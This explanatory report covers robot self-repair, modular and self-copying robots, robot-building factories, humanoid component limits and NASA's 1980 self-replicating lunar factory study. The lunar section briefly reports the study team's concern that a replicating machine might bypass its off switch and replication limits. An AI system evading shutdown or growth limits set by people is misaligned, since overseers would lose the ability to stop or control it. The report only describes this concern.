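Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University designed a team of small wheeled robots, Hex-DMR II, to replace each other's modules. Each robot has a central hub with room for 12 modules in two rings. It needs seven of them to do repairs: three for driving and one each for power, control, vision and handling other modules. A single screw fastens each module to the hub, and the repairing robot has a tool to turn it. Every module uses the same type of screw, so one procedure works for them all.

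To remove a module, the repairing robot turns until its camera finds a coloured marker on the broken robot. It drives up to the robot and circles it until it reads the barcode of the faulty module. It then pushes a pin into the module, undoes the screw and backs away. To fit the replacement, it looks for a gap where a barcode is missing and reverses the steps.

The robots could repeatedly remove a module without human control, but Davis found that they were less reliable at fitting one. A module sags or shifts slightly while the robot carries it, and may then not line up with the hub.

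Sevimli (2015), in *Testbed for Robotic Team-Assisted Repair*, tested a repair involving three robots. One lacked a power module, another carried a spare and a small lift, and a third moved the spare between them. The repair worked in 14 of 15 attempts (93%), but with so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. A person drove the robots and watched every step to correct misalignments. The test started with an empty slot, so the robots did not have to remove a faulty module first.

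Sevimli thought an autonomous version was very unlikely to work. The job had ten steps, each dependent on the one before. If a robot succeeded at each step 90% of the time, it would finish the job 35% of the time. To match the human operator's 93%, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.3% of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and try again.

The procedure also assumes that the robots already know which module is faulty. Replacing a whole module can discard working parts, since the drive module contains a wheel, a motor and a circuit board. Sevimli suggested smaller modules, so that a robot could replace a wheel and keep the motor.

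Peck, Timmis and Tyrrell studied another improvement, in which modules remove and replace a faulty neighbour while the larger robot they form keeps moving. The robot could then continue its task during the repair.

Ordinary robots can do a little of this work on themselves. The Japanese robot that tightened its own screws in 2019 was a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. In *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves*, Ackerman (2019) reports that the University of Tokyo team gave it design data showing where all its screws were. It couldn't sense a loose screw directly, but it could detect that its pose didn't match its digital model, or a person could point to the screw. In tight spots it had to release and regrip the Allen key for each part of a turn, and it couldn't reach every screw. Ackerman gives no success rate. The robot also fitted hooks to itself for carrying things,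 but it didn't replace any failed parts.

### Robot Metabolism

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) at Columbia University combined several of these abilities in one machine. The group included Hod Lipson, who had also worked on the 2006 robot that modelled its own body. They use "metabolism" to mean that a robot grows by taking in modules from its surroundings or from other robots, and discards those it no longer needs. The only outside help they allow is energy, ready-made parts and other robots of the same kind.

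The Truss Link is a robot module, a 280-gram bar that can extend from 28 to 43 cm. The magnet at each end can turn freely, so two bars can snap together from a wide range of angles. To detach, a bar contracts fully and pulls its magnets back inside.

In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

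The stick made the tetrahedron 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope, raising its speed from about 1.8 to 3 millimetres a second. Growth didn't always make the robot faster. The triangle moved at only about a quarter of the speed of a single bar, but it could steer, while a single bar could only go forwards and backwards.

A person controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. The team still made 37 attempts to fold the tetrahedron while the operator practised and they adjusted the obstacle and carpet. After the final adjustment, they first succeeded on the sixth try.

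To see what would happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random motor commands. The flat shape with a tail appeared in 44.3% of the runs, partly because the bars started in favourable positions. No tetrahedron appeared. They argued that one would have formed eventually, but the chance per run is probably below about 0.15%.

The bars could also reconnect. The researchers let three shapes crawl off a 30 cm ledge and break apart, and each recovered its shape at least once. Several other attempts failed, some because bars rolled away.

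In another test, the tetrahedron replaced its walking stick. It attached itself to a fresh bar, dropped the old one, toppled twice to get into position and picked up the new one. It was walking again after a little over six minutes. Bars are programmed to let go when their batteries run low, though here a command triggered the release. A bar needs its own motors to let go, so one with a jammed motor might stay attached. Hex-DMR II avoids this problem because the repairing robot turns the screw.

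Wyder and colleagues argue that robots will have to look after themselves as economies come to depend on them. They think human engineers are unlikely to keep up with maintenance as the machines become more numerous and complex.

This depends on how much work each robot needs. At the 17 hours a year estimated earlier for a docked drone, a billion robots would need about 10 million full-time technicians, which is a large but not impossible number. The argument is stronger if there are many billions of robots, if each needs much more care, or if they work where people can't easily go. Even then, conventional robots could repair each other with ordinary tools and wouldn't have to be made of identical modules.

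### Copies made from finished modules

The Truss Links also came close to copying themselves. A tetrahedron with an extra bar as a walking stick stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of six bars by one corner. The six bars then joined to form a new tetrahedron. Once the researchers had settled on a layout, this worked in three of ten attempts. The new robot still needed a seventh bar, the walking stick, to match its helper.

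Members of Lipson's earlier group at Cornell had already built a robot that made a complete copy of itself. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2005) describes the robot, a stack of 10 cm cubes with electromagnets on their faces. Each cube could swivel about a diagonal, so a stack could bend over, pick up another cube and put it down elsewhere. A stack of four built a second stack in about two and a half minutes. The new stack helped with the final stage because the first couldn't reach over something as tall as itself.

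Chirikjian's group had used Lego to study how robots could copy themselves. *An Autonomous Self-Replicating Robotic System* (2003), by Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian, describes a robot that followed lines on the floor to collect a few large pieces and pushed them together into another robot.

*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022), from MIT, proposes robots that would build both structures and more robots from the same small blocks. The blocks carry power and data as well as weight. Neil Gershenfeld, one of the researchers, told MIT News that year that the robots could not quite make another robot that walked away. He said the force of the motors and the strength of the joints still needed work.

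People supplied most of what went into each system:

| System | Work by the robots | Supplied ready-made |
|---|---|---|
| Lego robots | Collected a few large pieces and joined them | Motors, sensors, a controller with batteries, and lines on the floor |
| Cornell cubes | Stacked four cubes | Complete cubes with motors, magnets, processors and the program; power from the table |
| MIT assemblers | Carried and joined blocks | Blocks, motors, electronics and a power source |
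| Truss Links | Lifted and joined bars | Complete bars with motors, magnets, batteries and controllers; a slotted platform and an operator |

The motors, chips and power sources came ready-made every time, and the robots did only the last few steps of assembly. Closure was close to zero, as it was for von Neumann's machine in its sea of spare parts.

The Cornell robot copied itself in two and a half minutes. If it and every copy kept doing so, there would be nearly 17 million robots after an hour, containing 67 million cubes. Their growth would depend on how fast a factory could make the cubes.

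These experiments show that a machine can assemble another as complex as itself. The achievement would be greater with simpler parts, because the robots would have to do more of the manufacturing.

### The cost of modularity

A good connector should be strong, easy for a robot to release and able to carry electricity, but it's hard to get all three. Yu and colleagues chose strength, with connectors that can withstand a pull of 3,500 newtons, roughly the weight of 350 kg, but people have to fasten six screws and nuts on each one. The magnets on the Truss Links are easy to join and separate but much weaker. They couldn't support the weight of a whole tetrahedron, so the robot lifting one had to brace its bar against the edge of the slot. Larger structures are harder to hold together because their weight increases faster than the strength of their connections. Wyder and colleagues found that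 three-dimensional structures were more likely to fail if more than four bars met at a point.

Modules that share power through their connectors can usually join only at certain angles. The Truss Links have no electrical contacts, so they can join at almost any angle, but each one needs its own batteries and wireless link. Low batteries and lost WiFi connections were among the common causes of failure when one robot tried to help build another.

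Electrical contacts can fail as well. The first version of Hex-DMR had 20 contacts per module, or 120 in a six-module robot. The second has four per module, or 28 in a seven-module robot. If each contact had a one in 1,000 chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad contact in the robot would fall from about 11% to 3%. Smaller modules would waste fewer good parts in a repair but need more connectors.

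Repeating the same equipment in every module adds weight and cost. In Yu and colleagues' robots, the ball containing the motor, battery and electronics makes up about 70% of each module's 1.4 kg. A five-module robot carries five batteries and five processors, which also lets a severed leg keep moving. Yu and colleagues accept that the most agile conventional robots may outmanoeuvre theirs. The materials for each Truss Link cost more than $200, so those for the seven-bar robot cost more than $1,400. Mass production might reduce the cost a lot, but Wyder and colleagues think industry will first want to see a profitable use.

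Hex-DMR II's single screw is a reasonable compromise, since it holds a module firmly and a robot can turn it. But the robot can be misaligned by only about 2.5 mm, and misalignment was the main reason the system's autonomous repairs were unreliable.

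## Factories where robots build robots

Building a robot in a factory is easier than repairing one in the field. The same parts arrive at the same place thousands of times, and the robots that join them don't have to take them apart. The Japanese company FANUC, which makes industrial arms and the electronic controls for machine tools, has used robots to make robots since the early 1980s. In 2026, makers of humanoids began to describe their own factories as places where robots build robots.

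### FANUC's plant near Mount Fuji

In the mid-1970s, a Japanese government study imagined a factory in which 10 people did the work of 750. In September 1980, FANUC told a conference in Tokyo that it would soon open a plant where robots made other robots almost without human help. According to Freitas and Zachary, the company expected the plant to make about $70 million worth of robots and electronics in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. After five years, it expected the plant to make $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number for that output.

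Cooper's *Brother Robot* reported that by May 1981 the plant had 30 robots and was making 350 a month. Most of the staff worked only eight hours a day. The rest of the time, the robots worked alone while one employee watched on video cameras. FANUC had developed a robot to replace this employee, which would switch off the whole plant if something went wrong. That would have automated noticing the fault, the first step of the maintenance loop, but the other steps would still have had to wait until the staff came in.

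FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) records only that the factory achieved unmanned machining at night in 1980, which is less than the company announced. Machining, which means cutting metal parts to shape, is easier to leave unattended than assembly because a machine tool can work on one firmly held part for a long time.

Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987) describes a FANUC motor plant as fully automated, although it had 70 workers alongside its 130 robots. It made 18,000 motors a month with a tenth of the staff of a conventional plant. FANUC had redesigned the motors with far fewer parts so that robots could assemble them. It also cut the parts in a motor controller from 1,070 to 573, and robots then assembled one in six minutes instead of 90. Across the whole Mount Fuji site, the company's 400 or so robots only slightly outnumbered its production workers.

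### A month without people

In 2002 FANUC began using robot cells, which are groups of machine tools with robots to load and unload them. The cells could run unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days, but this doesn't mean that a whole robot factory ran for a month without anyone in it.

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that has made parts for robots since 2018. The work goes roughly like this:

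1. A robot picks raw workpieces out of a jumbled pile with a magnet or a suction gripper.
2. Driverless carts connect this area to 13 groups of cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots.
3. In a cell, a robot finds the workpiece with a camera and loads it into a machine tool.
4. After the cutting, a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the rough edges.
5. Automatic equipment feeds parts to a measuring machine, and a conveyor takes finished ones to the robot factory next door.

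Minor stoppages are the main threat to a long run, so if a camera fails to find a workpiece, the system tries again instead of waiting for help. The supply of workpieces matters as much as the robots. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) argues that most accounts of the 720-hour system overlooked its material-handling equipment, which came from another company, Seibu Electric.

A 720-hour run also requires very reliable machines. Suppose a cell has five machine tools and five robots, any of which can stop it. For an even chance of finishing the run without a fault that needs a person, each machine must average about 10,000 hours between such faults. For a 90% chance, the average must be about 68,000 hours, or nearly eight years. The machines can be less reliable if the cell can keep running with one of them down.

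FANUC has automated some of the servicing too. In its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, which it consolidated in 2024, equipment changes the jaws that hold parts in the lathes and supplies the cutting fluid. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, devices clean the dies that shape the metal in the factory that makes robot controller cabinets. These jobs are all frequent and predictable, like charging a drone. FANUC also replaced some cables in the cabinet factory with wireless links because cables caused trouble.

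People still do the work that the robots don't. Shinichi Tanzawa, the head of FANUC Europe, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that only a handful of people worked in some of the factories. Most of the staff were engineers behind the scenes, who received an alarm by phone if a problem occurred. Anderson (2014) reports in *More Robots = More Jobs* that visitors who toured a factory in 2014 saw only one worker, who was carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment.

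Assembly is less automated than machining. FANUC's *NEWS 2023-Ⅲ* (2023) describes robot-run assembly cells at the Tsukuba robot factory, but also a manual process to which the company had added robots to tighten bolts and reduce the number of workers. At its other plants, people and robots fit heavy parts together.

By 2023 FANUC could make more than 15,000 robots a month, over 40 times as many as the plant made in 1981. The company and its subsidiaries had 10,113 employees in March 2025, according to FANUC (2026). Many of them work outside production, in areas such as design, sales and repair. Robots help to build FANUC's robots, but customers still rely on a large human organisation to keep those robots running. FANUC has more than 280 service locations around the world and keeps more than 3 million spare parts in stock. Service accounts for 17% of its sales.

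### UBTech's factory in Liuzhou

UBTech, which makes the battery-swapping Walker S2, started production at a new factory in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) puts the factory's capacity at 10,000 industrial humanoids a year and says a robot can leave the line every 10 minutes.

At one robot every 10 minutes, building 10,000 robots would take 1,667 hours, or about 32 hours a week for a year. Running around the clock, the line would make more than 52,000 a year. Either that pace is a peak rate or UBTech plans to run the line for roughly one shift a day, which would make sense if the line needs people.

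The humanoids in the factory mostly move things. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that UBTech's Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 unload and stack goods, load materials and carry them around the floor. Final assembly uses driverless vehicles, rotating worktables, power-assisted manipulators and robot arms that can work beside people. Such manipulators typically take the weight of a part while a person guides it, so people probably do a good deal of the assembly. Kanchwala doesn't say how many people work there or describe a humanoid fastening one part to another.

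Software that UBTech developed with Siemens schedules the work, distributes materials and monitors quality. Each finished robot is tested for more than four hours, so at full pace at least 24 would be in testing at once. It then passes through a lit inspection tunnel. Driverless vehicles and forklifts take the robots to an automated storage area with room for 112, about 19 hours of production at full pace.

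The humanoids' role in the factory is closer to carrying parts to the people and other machines that build robots, although UBTech says the factory fully achieves "robots building robots". FANUC's arms were doing more of the building decades ago. Carrying parts is still useful, because moving materials takes a lot of labour in most factories.

### Planned output and actual output

A factory can produce far less than its capacity. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that the American company Agility's RoboFab factory has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year but was making only about 150 to 500. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. FANUC could make nearly that many robot arms in a month.

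The opening of the Liuzhou factory therefore doesn't show that UBTech is making 10,000 robots a year. Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) reports that XPeng, a Chinese car maker, has begun automated production of its IRON humanoid, and the same caution applies there. The "first" in the headline can apply only to humanoids, since FANUC's plant opened more than four decades earlier.

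Agile Robots, a German company, has a factory in Munich where robots assemble other robots, including its Agile ONE humanoid. People still assemble the hands and complete the final assembly, according to *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026). The company aims to ship thousands of units this year, though that target may include the other kinds of robot it sells.

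Tesla's figure is by far the largest. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, from October 2026, production of Tesla's Optimus is ramping up to hit 20,000 robots a week. That is more than a million a year, or 65 times the world's output in 2025. The figure is much more plausible as a target than as a rate Tesla had already reached, partly because so many robots would require a huge number of parts.

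### Tracing the parts of a joint

Final assembly is the last step in a long chain. A hip joint, for instance, arrives at the assembly line as an actuator or as a few large parts. One level back, the main parts are:

- a servo motor, which turns the joint under precise control;
- a reducer, a set of gears that trades the motor's speed for enough force to lift a leg;
- an encoder, which measures the joint's angle;
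- a controller, which regulates the current to the motor.

Another level back in the supply chain, the motor needs copper wire, steel and magnets, which usually contain rare-earth metals. The reducer needs hardened steel and machines that can cut gear teeth to within micrometres. The encoder and controller need chips. Each of these comes from a different industry with its own specialised machines. Some humanoids also have joints that push and pull, in which a screw converts the motor's rotation into straight movement. Precise screws need their own grinding machines.

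Reducers are the scarcest of the main parts. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers for joints that carry a lot of weight, four cycloidal ones for joints such as the elbows, and about 12 strain wave gears for tight spaces such as the wrists. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, 2 million cycloidal reducers and 12 million strain wave gears a year. Dividing each of these figures by the number a robot needs gives the ceilings in the first three rows below. The other rows use the same method.

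| Component | Humanoids a year that current world production could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the entire supply of every component, so the real limits are lower. However, data on some components are scarce, and Denain and Rivière think they have probably underestimated how many are made. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful enough that robots would barely affect their supply.

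If Optimus used the same parts as this typical robot, building Tesla's 20,000 a week would take twice the world's current output of planetary reducers. But its hands are much more complicated, with about 50 actuators each, and Denain and Rivière think such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, current production would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids a year.

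More factories could raise these limits. Making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, as making chips does. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with a huge surge in demand.

They also estimate that factories assembling 10 million humanoids a year would cover about 110 million square feet (10 million square metres), take about 40,000 people to build and need another 40,000 to 120,000 to run. The estimate for running them may be optimistic. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people to make 10,000 robots a year. At that ratio, 10 million robots a year would take 500,000 people, though larger factories should need fewer people per robot. Neither staffing figure includes the workers who make the reducers, magnets and chips.

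FANUC covers more of this chain than most robot makers. It makes its own motors, amplifiers, castings, plastic parts and controller cabinets, and uses robots in all of those factories. But it still buys raw materials and many parts, and keeps stocks from several suppliers in case one fails. UBTech also relies heavily on suppliers. Its vice-president Pang Jianxin said in People's Daily's *«Robots construyendo robots»* (2026) that mass-producing complex components without China's supply chain would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantage.

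### How long the robots last

A factory can enlarge a fleet of robots only if it makes them faster than they wear out. The best endurance figure for a humanoid in a factory is still Figure 02's 1,250 hours over eleven months at BMW, or about 26 hours a week. FANUC's arms run around the clock, according to Tanzawa, so they pass 1,250 hours in about 52 days. A single 720-hour run in one of FANUC's cells is more than half of Figure 02's total.

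The humanoid may have had working life left after 1,250 hours, but nobody has shown how much longer one would last. Industrial arms have a much longer record. FANUC stocks parts for models it no longer makes and promises to maintain its products for as long as customers use them, so some of its machines must outlast their production runs.

A humanoid's working life limits the size of the fleet a factory can sustain. If humanoids work 16 hours a day and wear out after 5,000 hours, each lasts about ten months, and the Liuzhou factory at full capacity could sustain a fleet of at most about 8,600. If they last 50,000 hours, the same factory could sustain 86,000. Longer-lasting robots would also need replacing less often, which would take fewer reducers and motors.

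Humanoids may wear out faster than robot arms because they have more joints that can fail, carry their own batteries, and absorb the shock of each step.

### Why robot production didn't run away

Freitas and Zachary expected that robots making robots would set off a feedback loop. Robots would become cheaper, so more factories would use them, and the extra demand would lead to more automation and still cheaper robots. They called the result "superautomation".

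FANUC's experience suggests that the loop is fairly weak. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and that production doubles about every eight years on recent trends. One likely reason is that assembly accounts for only part of a robot's cost. If assembly were a tenth of the cost, robots that did all of it for free would make the product only 10% cheaper.

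Demand has also limited production. When FANUC made its 750,000th robot, it was producing about 8,000 a month but could have made 11,000, according to IFR's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*.

If humanoids could do most manual jobs, demand would probably no longer be a limit, and the supply of parts would matter more. Denain and Rivière leave robots building robots out of their forecasts because they expect it to become important only after the first few waves of production. By then, capable robots could help build factories and make components as well as assemble other robots. More humanoids working at Liuzhou could reduce the labour needed there, but humanoids would have to work in the plants that make reducers to get past the 500,000 ceiling.

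## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

A factory that made its own reducers would still need steel, magnets and chips from other industries. In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA traced this supply chain back to raw materials and sketched a factory that would dig up lunar soil and use it to build more of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design in detail.

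### A constructor, a copier and a tape

The team's theoretical starting point was von Neumann's kinematic machine, which operates in a "sea" of spare parts. It has three components: a constructor, a copier and an instruction tape. The constructor follows the tape, throwing back any part that doesn't match, until it has built a second constructor and copier with a blank tape. The copier then fills the blank tape, and the last instruction switches the new machine on.

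Von Neumann's machine uses its tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to copy. The tape has to describe the constructor and the copier but not itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it. This answers an old objection to self-copying machines, that a machine carrying a complete description of itself would seem to need a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on forever.

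Let M be the constructor and copier together, and let D(M) be the tape that describes them. The complete machine is M + D(M). Reading D(M) produces another M, and copying D(M) produces another D(M), so the result is a second complete machine. If the machine only read its tape, its offspring would have no instructions and couldn't reproduce. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for the next generation.

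Von Neumann described this machine only informally. His formal proof was for a more abstract machine, a pattern that copies itself on a grid whose squares change according to fixed rules.

How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends largely on what its surroundings supply. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of robots that are each complete except for one fuse. A working robot could "reproduce" by plugging a fuse into its neighbour. The lunar factory would have to start from soil, and the team estimated that its instructions might take a trillion bits, about 100 times the team's estimate for the human genome.

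### How the study took up replication

People at NASA were already discussing the idea. In June 1979, a symposium at Woods Hole had reached encouraging conclusions about self-replicating machines. A member of the NASA Advisory Council later asked why people were approaching the subject so timidly, and suggested programming a computer-controlled lathe to reproduce itself, since a lathe can make a lathe.

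In a note published with the study, W. E. Bradley recalls objecting that a lathe can't make another lathe without a motor, a tool grinder and many other additions. He thought a whole workshop was more promising. Bradley had visited Sprout-Waldron, a company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that made machinery for farms and paper mills. It had a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop, and a toolroom that kept the other equipment working. Bradley thought the site, with people running it, could duplicate everything except perhaps its foundry. Mobile robots called "factons" might then replace the people and assemble more factons, though computer chips would still have to come from outside.

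The summer study met at the University of Santa Clara in California from June to August 1980. Its replication team was partly trying to solve a maintenance problem. A lunar factory would eventually use up the nearby minerals, fall into disrepair or become obsolete, and people would have to go there to rebuild it. A factory that could build its own successors would largely avoid this. NASA's summary of the team's chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes its subject as automating the maintenance and repair of a lunar mining and manufacturing facility.

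The team considered two designs. One factory would build separate, complete copies of itself. The other would start as a small "seed" and grow outwards, though it could also build new seeds for other sites. The team worked out the second design in more detail.

### What the seed would do

The seed would weigh 100 tons, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. Earlier estimates for factories that could make only some of their own parts had ranged from 15 to 107 tons. A much smaller seed would have been difficult because some equipment is hard to shrink. The acid plant, for example, could not weigh much less than a ton.

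After landing, the seed would set itself up and begin work:

1. Robots put up a temporary solar array and three radio beacons. The beacons let vehicles find their position to within a centimetre.
2. Two mining robots, based on front loaders, level the site. Five paving robots then focus sunlight with large mirrors and melt the ground into basalt slabs a metre square. At about six slabs per robot per day, a floor 120 metres across takes a year.
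3. Other robots install the main computer at the centre, partly buried to protect it from radiation, and raise a roof of solar cells over the floor.
4. The mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory, bring in about 4,000 tons of soil a year, and take the waste back to fill the pit.
5. The chemical plant sorts the soil into minerals and treats them with hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements.
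6. The fabrication section casts parts from basalt, iron and aluminium, and finishes them with lasers. It also makes electronics.
7. Assembly robots put the parts together and inspect the result. Mobile robots then install the new machines at the factory's edge.

The team used beacons because driving by camera over rough ground was too hard for the computers of the time. The mining robots would still need some computer vision, since they would change the landscape as they dug, and this would require cameras and software well beyond what existed in 1980.

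The team's estimates for each part of the seed were:

| Part of the seed | Mass (tons) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical plant | 15–76 | 380–11,000 |
| Fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 | 56–76 |
| Main computer | 2.2 | 37 |
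| Solar roof | 22 | supplies the power |
| **Total** | **63–146** | **470–11,500** |

For planning, the team settled on a seed of 100 tons and 1.7 megawatts and assumed that it could make another 100 tons of its own machinery in one working year. The mass and time were trial values, which the team found consistent with its estimates but did not derive from a finished design.

The highest estimate for fabrication equipment is about 150 times the lowest, so the team had little idea how much of it the seed would need. The totals also leave out an electronics plant of about 3 tons.

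With the Sun overhead, a roof 120 metres across would receive about 16 megawatts of sunlight. Solar cells with 15% efficiency, which the team assumed for its other design, would turn that into 2.4 megawatts of electricity. That is enough for the planned 1.7 megawatts while the Sun is high, but not for anything near 11.5 megawatts. The design therefore works only if the chemical plant, which uses at least 80% of the power, is close to the efficient end of its range.

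### Repairs and the people in charge

The factory would make its own spare parts, and the mobile robots that installed new machines would also do repairs. If a vehicle broke down outside, a mining robot would tow it in. The seed would need at least two mining robots so that digging could continue while one was busy or broken. A week's supply of soil in the hoppers and a stock of parts in the warehouse would keep the rest of the factory running while one section was down.

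Bradley also suggested a way to repair software. A machine would compare its program with another machine's copy and, if they differed, consult a third or fourth copy to find the error. The final test of a program would be whether it could still produce a working replica. Comparing copies would catch accidental damage to one copy but not a mistake in the original that every machine had inherited.

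The team aimed for a factory that ran without people, partly because that was the greatest technical challenge. It also described easier arrangements, in which workers on Earth would control the machines remotely or supervise the factory's computer as it handled routine jobs. The team thought a few people might have to live on site to deal with unforeseen problems.

People would also decide how far the factory should grow. Its instructions could stop replication after a set number of copies, and a signal from Earth could cut the main power. But the team could not rule out that a machine might bypass its off switch. The team concluded that such a machine would need to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and alter its own structure. A factory that could handle unexpected repairs without people might need much the same abilities.

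### Three kinds of closure

Closure, the share of its needs that a system supplies for itself, applies to matter, energy and information:

- **Matter:** the factory can obtain and shape every material in its own machines.
- **Energy:** it can generate enough power, in a usable form, to build and run them.
- **Information:** it can control all the work.

A factory controlled by workers on Earth could have full closure for matter and energy but would lack it for information.

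A factory that can make every kind of part it contains may still be unable to copy itself if it can't make enough of each part quickly enough. Suppose a copy needs 10,000 bearings and the factory makes one an hour. The bearings alone would take nearly 14 months, so the factory would miss its one-year target. A second bearing machine would solve that problem, but the factory would then have to make that machine's parts too. The team's method was to add machines until no gaps remained, then remove any surplus capacity. They checked transport, computing and repair in the same way.

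### How much the Moon could supply

Earlier studies of factories in space had estimated closure at 90 to 96%. The remaining 4 to 10% consisted of parts that were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These factories were not meant to copy themselves, so a self-replicating one might achieve lower closure.

The team made its own estimate for chemical elements. For each element, it calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of itself:

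R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed was 93%. Lunar soil is about 13% iron, so a factory that was half iron would need only about 4 kg of soil to supply the iron for each kilogram of factory. Copper makes up 14 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that was 1% copper would need about 750 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory. The same soil can supply all the elements, so the total needed depends on the element with the highest R.

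The team compared three possible compositions:

| What the factory is made of | Number of elements | Soil per kg of factory for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler mix based on US consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's mix for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

All three mixes reached 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil. Supplying the last few percent took 10 to 1,000 times as much soil. A factory that extracted all 84 elements might take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

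The team designed the factory around common elements. Its wires, for example, would be aluminium wrapped in spun basalt, and copper is not on the team's list of necessary elements. Boron was harder to leave out because the factory needed it for solar cells and computer chips. Boron makes up only about 5 parts per million of lunar soil, and the team's list of typical lunar minerals included no source of it.

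A factory with full closure for elements may still be unable to make all its own parts. The Moon has plenty of silicon, but turning it into a working processor takes extreme purity and a long series of specialised machines. The team presented its result as showing that closure was plausible, and accepted that a rigorous demonstration would require a detailed breakdown of the entire factory.

### What the last few percent cost

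If a factory has closure *c* by mass, each ton of imported parts supports 1/(1 − *c*) tons of machinery:

| Closure | Machinery per imported ton | Imports for each 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10 tons |
| 96% | 25 tons | 4 tons |
| 99% | 100 tons | 1 ton |

Going from 90% to 99% therefore cuts imports by a factor of ten, although the share of its own mass that the factory makes rises by only nine percentage points. The team thought a factory might do best to make 90 to 95% and import the rest, because the last few percent were so expensive to supply locally. This makes sense on the Moon if rockets keep arriving from Earth.

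However, imports have to grow as fast as the factory does. If rockets could deliver only 100 tons of parts a year, a factory with 96% closure could add at most 2,500 tons of machinery a year, however large it became, so its growth would be steady instead of exponential. If deliveries stopped, the factory could make no more complete copies once its stock of imported parts ran out. Repairs that needed those parts would also become impossible, and a one-ton machine could stop for lack of a few grams of chips.

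### Thousands of years or a few decades

The case for replication rests on exponential growth. A plant that made 100 tons of goods a year and never grew would need 6,000 years to make 600,000 tons. A factory that could copy itself would need less than 15. It would spend the first year unpacking and the next 13 doubling its size each year, and the resulting 8,192 units could together make the 600,000 tons in about nine months.

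These are working years, and the team's growth table counts each one as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. The growing factory would therefore take nearly 30 calendar years, and the fixed one 12,000.

In a much more optimistic forecast, the team said the factory could match humanity's entire industrial output, about 4 billion tons a year, after 18 years of growth. These are also working years, equivalent to 36 calendar years. The forecast depends on what the team called "fast exponential" growth, in which all the existing units cooperate to build the next one. If one unit takes a year to build a copy, two would take six months and a thousand would take less than nine hours. The number of units would then grow by a factor approaching 2.7 a year instead of 2.

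Because of that small difference, the table gives about 3.7 billion tons a year for fast growth after 18 working years, but only 13 million for ordinary doubling. Fast growth seems unrealistic because some steps wouldn't go faster with more helpers. The paving robots, for instance, need a year to lay the floor for a seed. More robots could melt more slabs at once, but each slab would still need time to heat and cool.

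Wear would also slow the factory's growth, but the growth formula doesn't include it. If a fifth of the machinery needed replacing every year, the factory would grow by 80% a year instead of 100% and take about 15 working years instead of 13 to reach 8,192 units. If half needed replacing every year, it would take about 22.

Copying time matters more. At five working years per copy, the 13 doublings would take 65 working years, or 130 calendar years. Replication would still be far quicker than using a fixed plant, so the argument for it holds even if the team's estimate is badly wrong. But the argument fails if the factory does not achieve closure. At 96% closure, growing to 8,192 units would require about 33,000 tons of imported parts, or 330 times the mass of the original seed.

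### A demonstration in three stages

The team recommended starting with a small demonstration on Earth:

1. A robot assembles another robot and its computer from ready-made subassemblies, such as arm joints and circuit boards.
2. Robots make those subassemblies from smaller parts, including motors, bearings, gears and chips.
3. Robots build the machines that make the parts.

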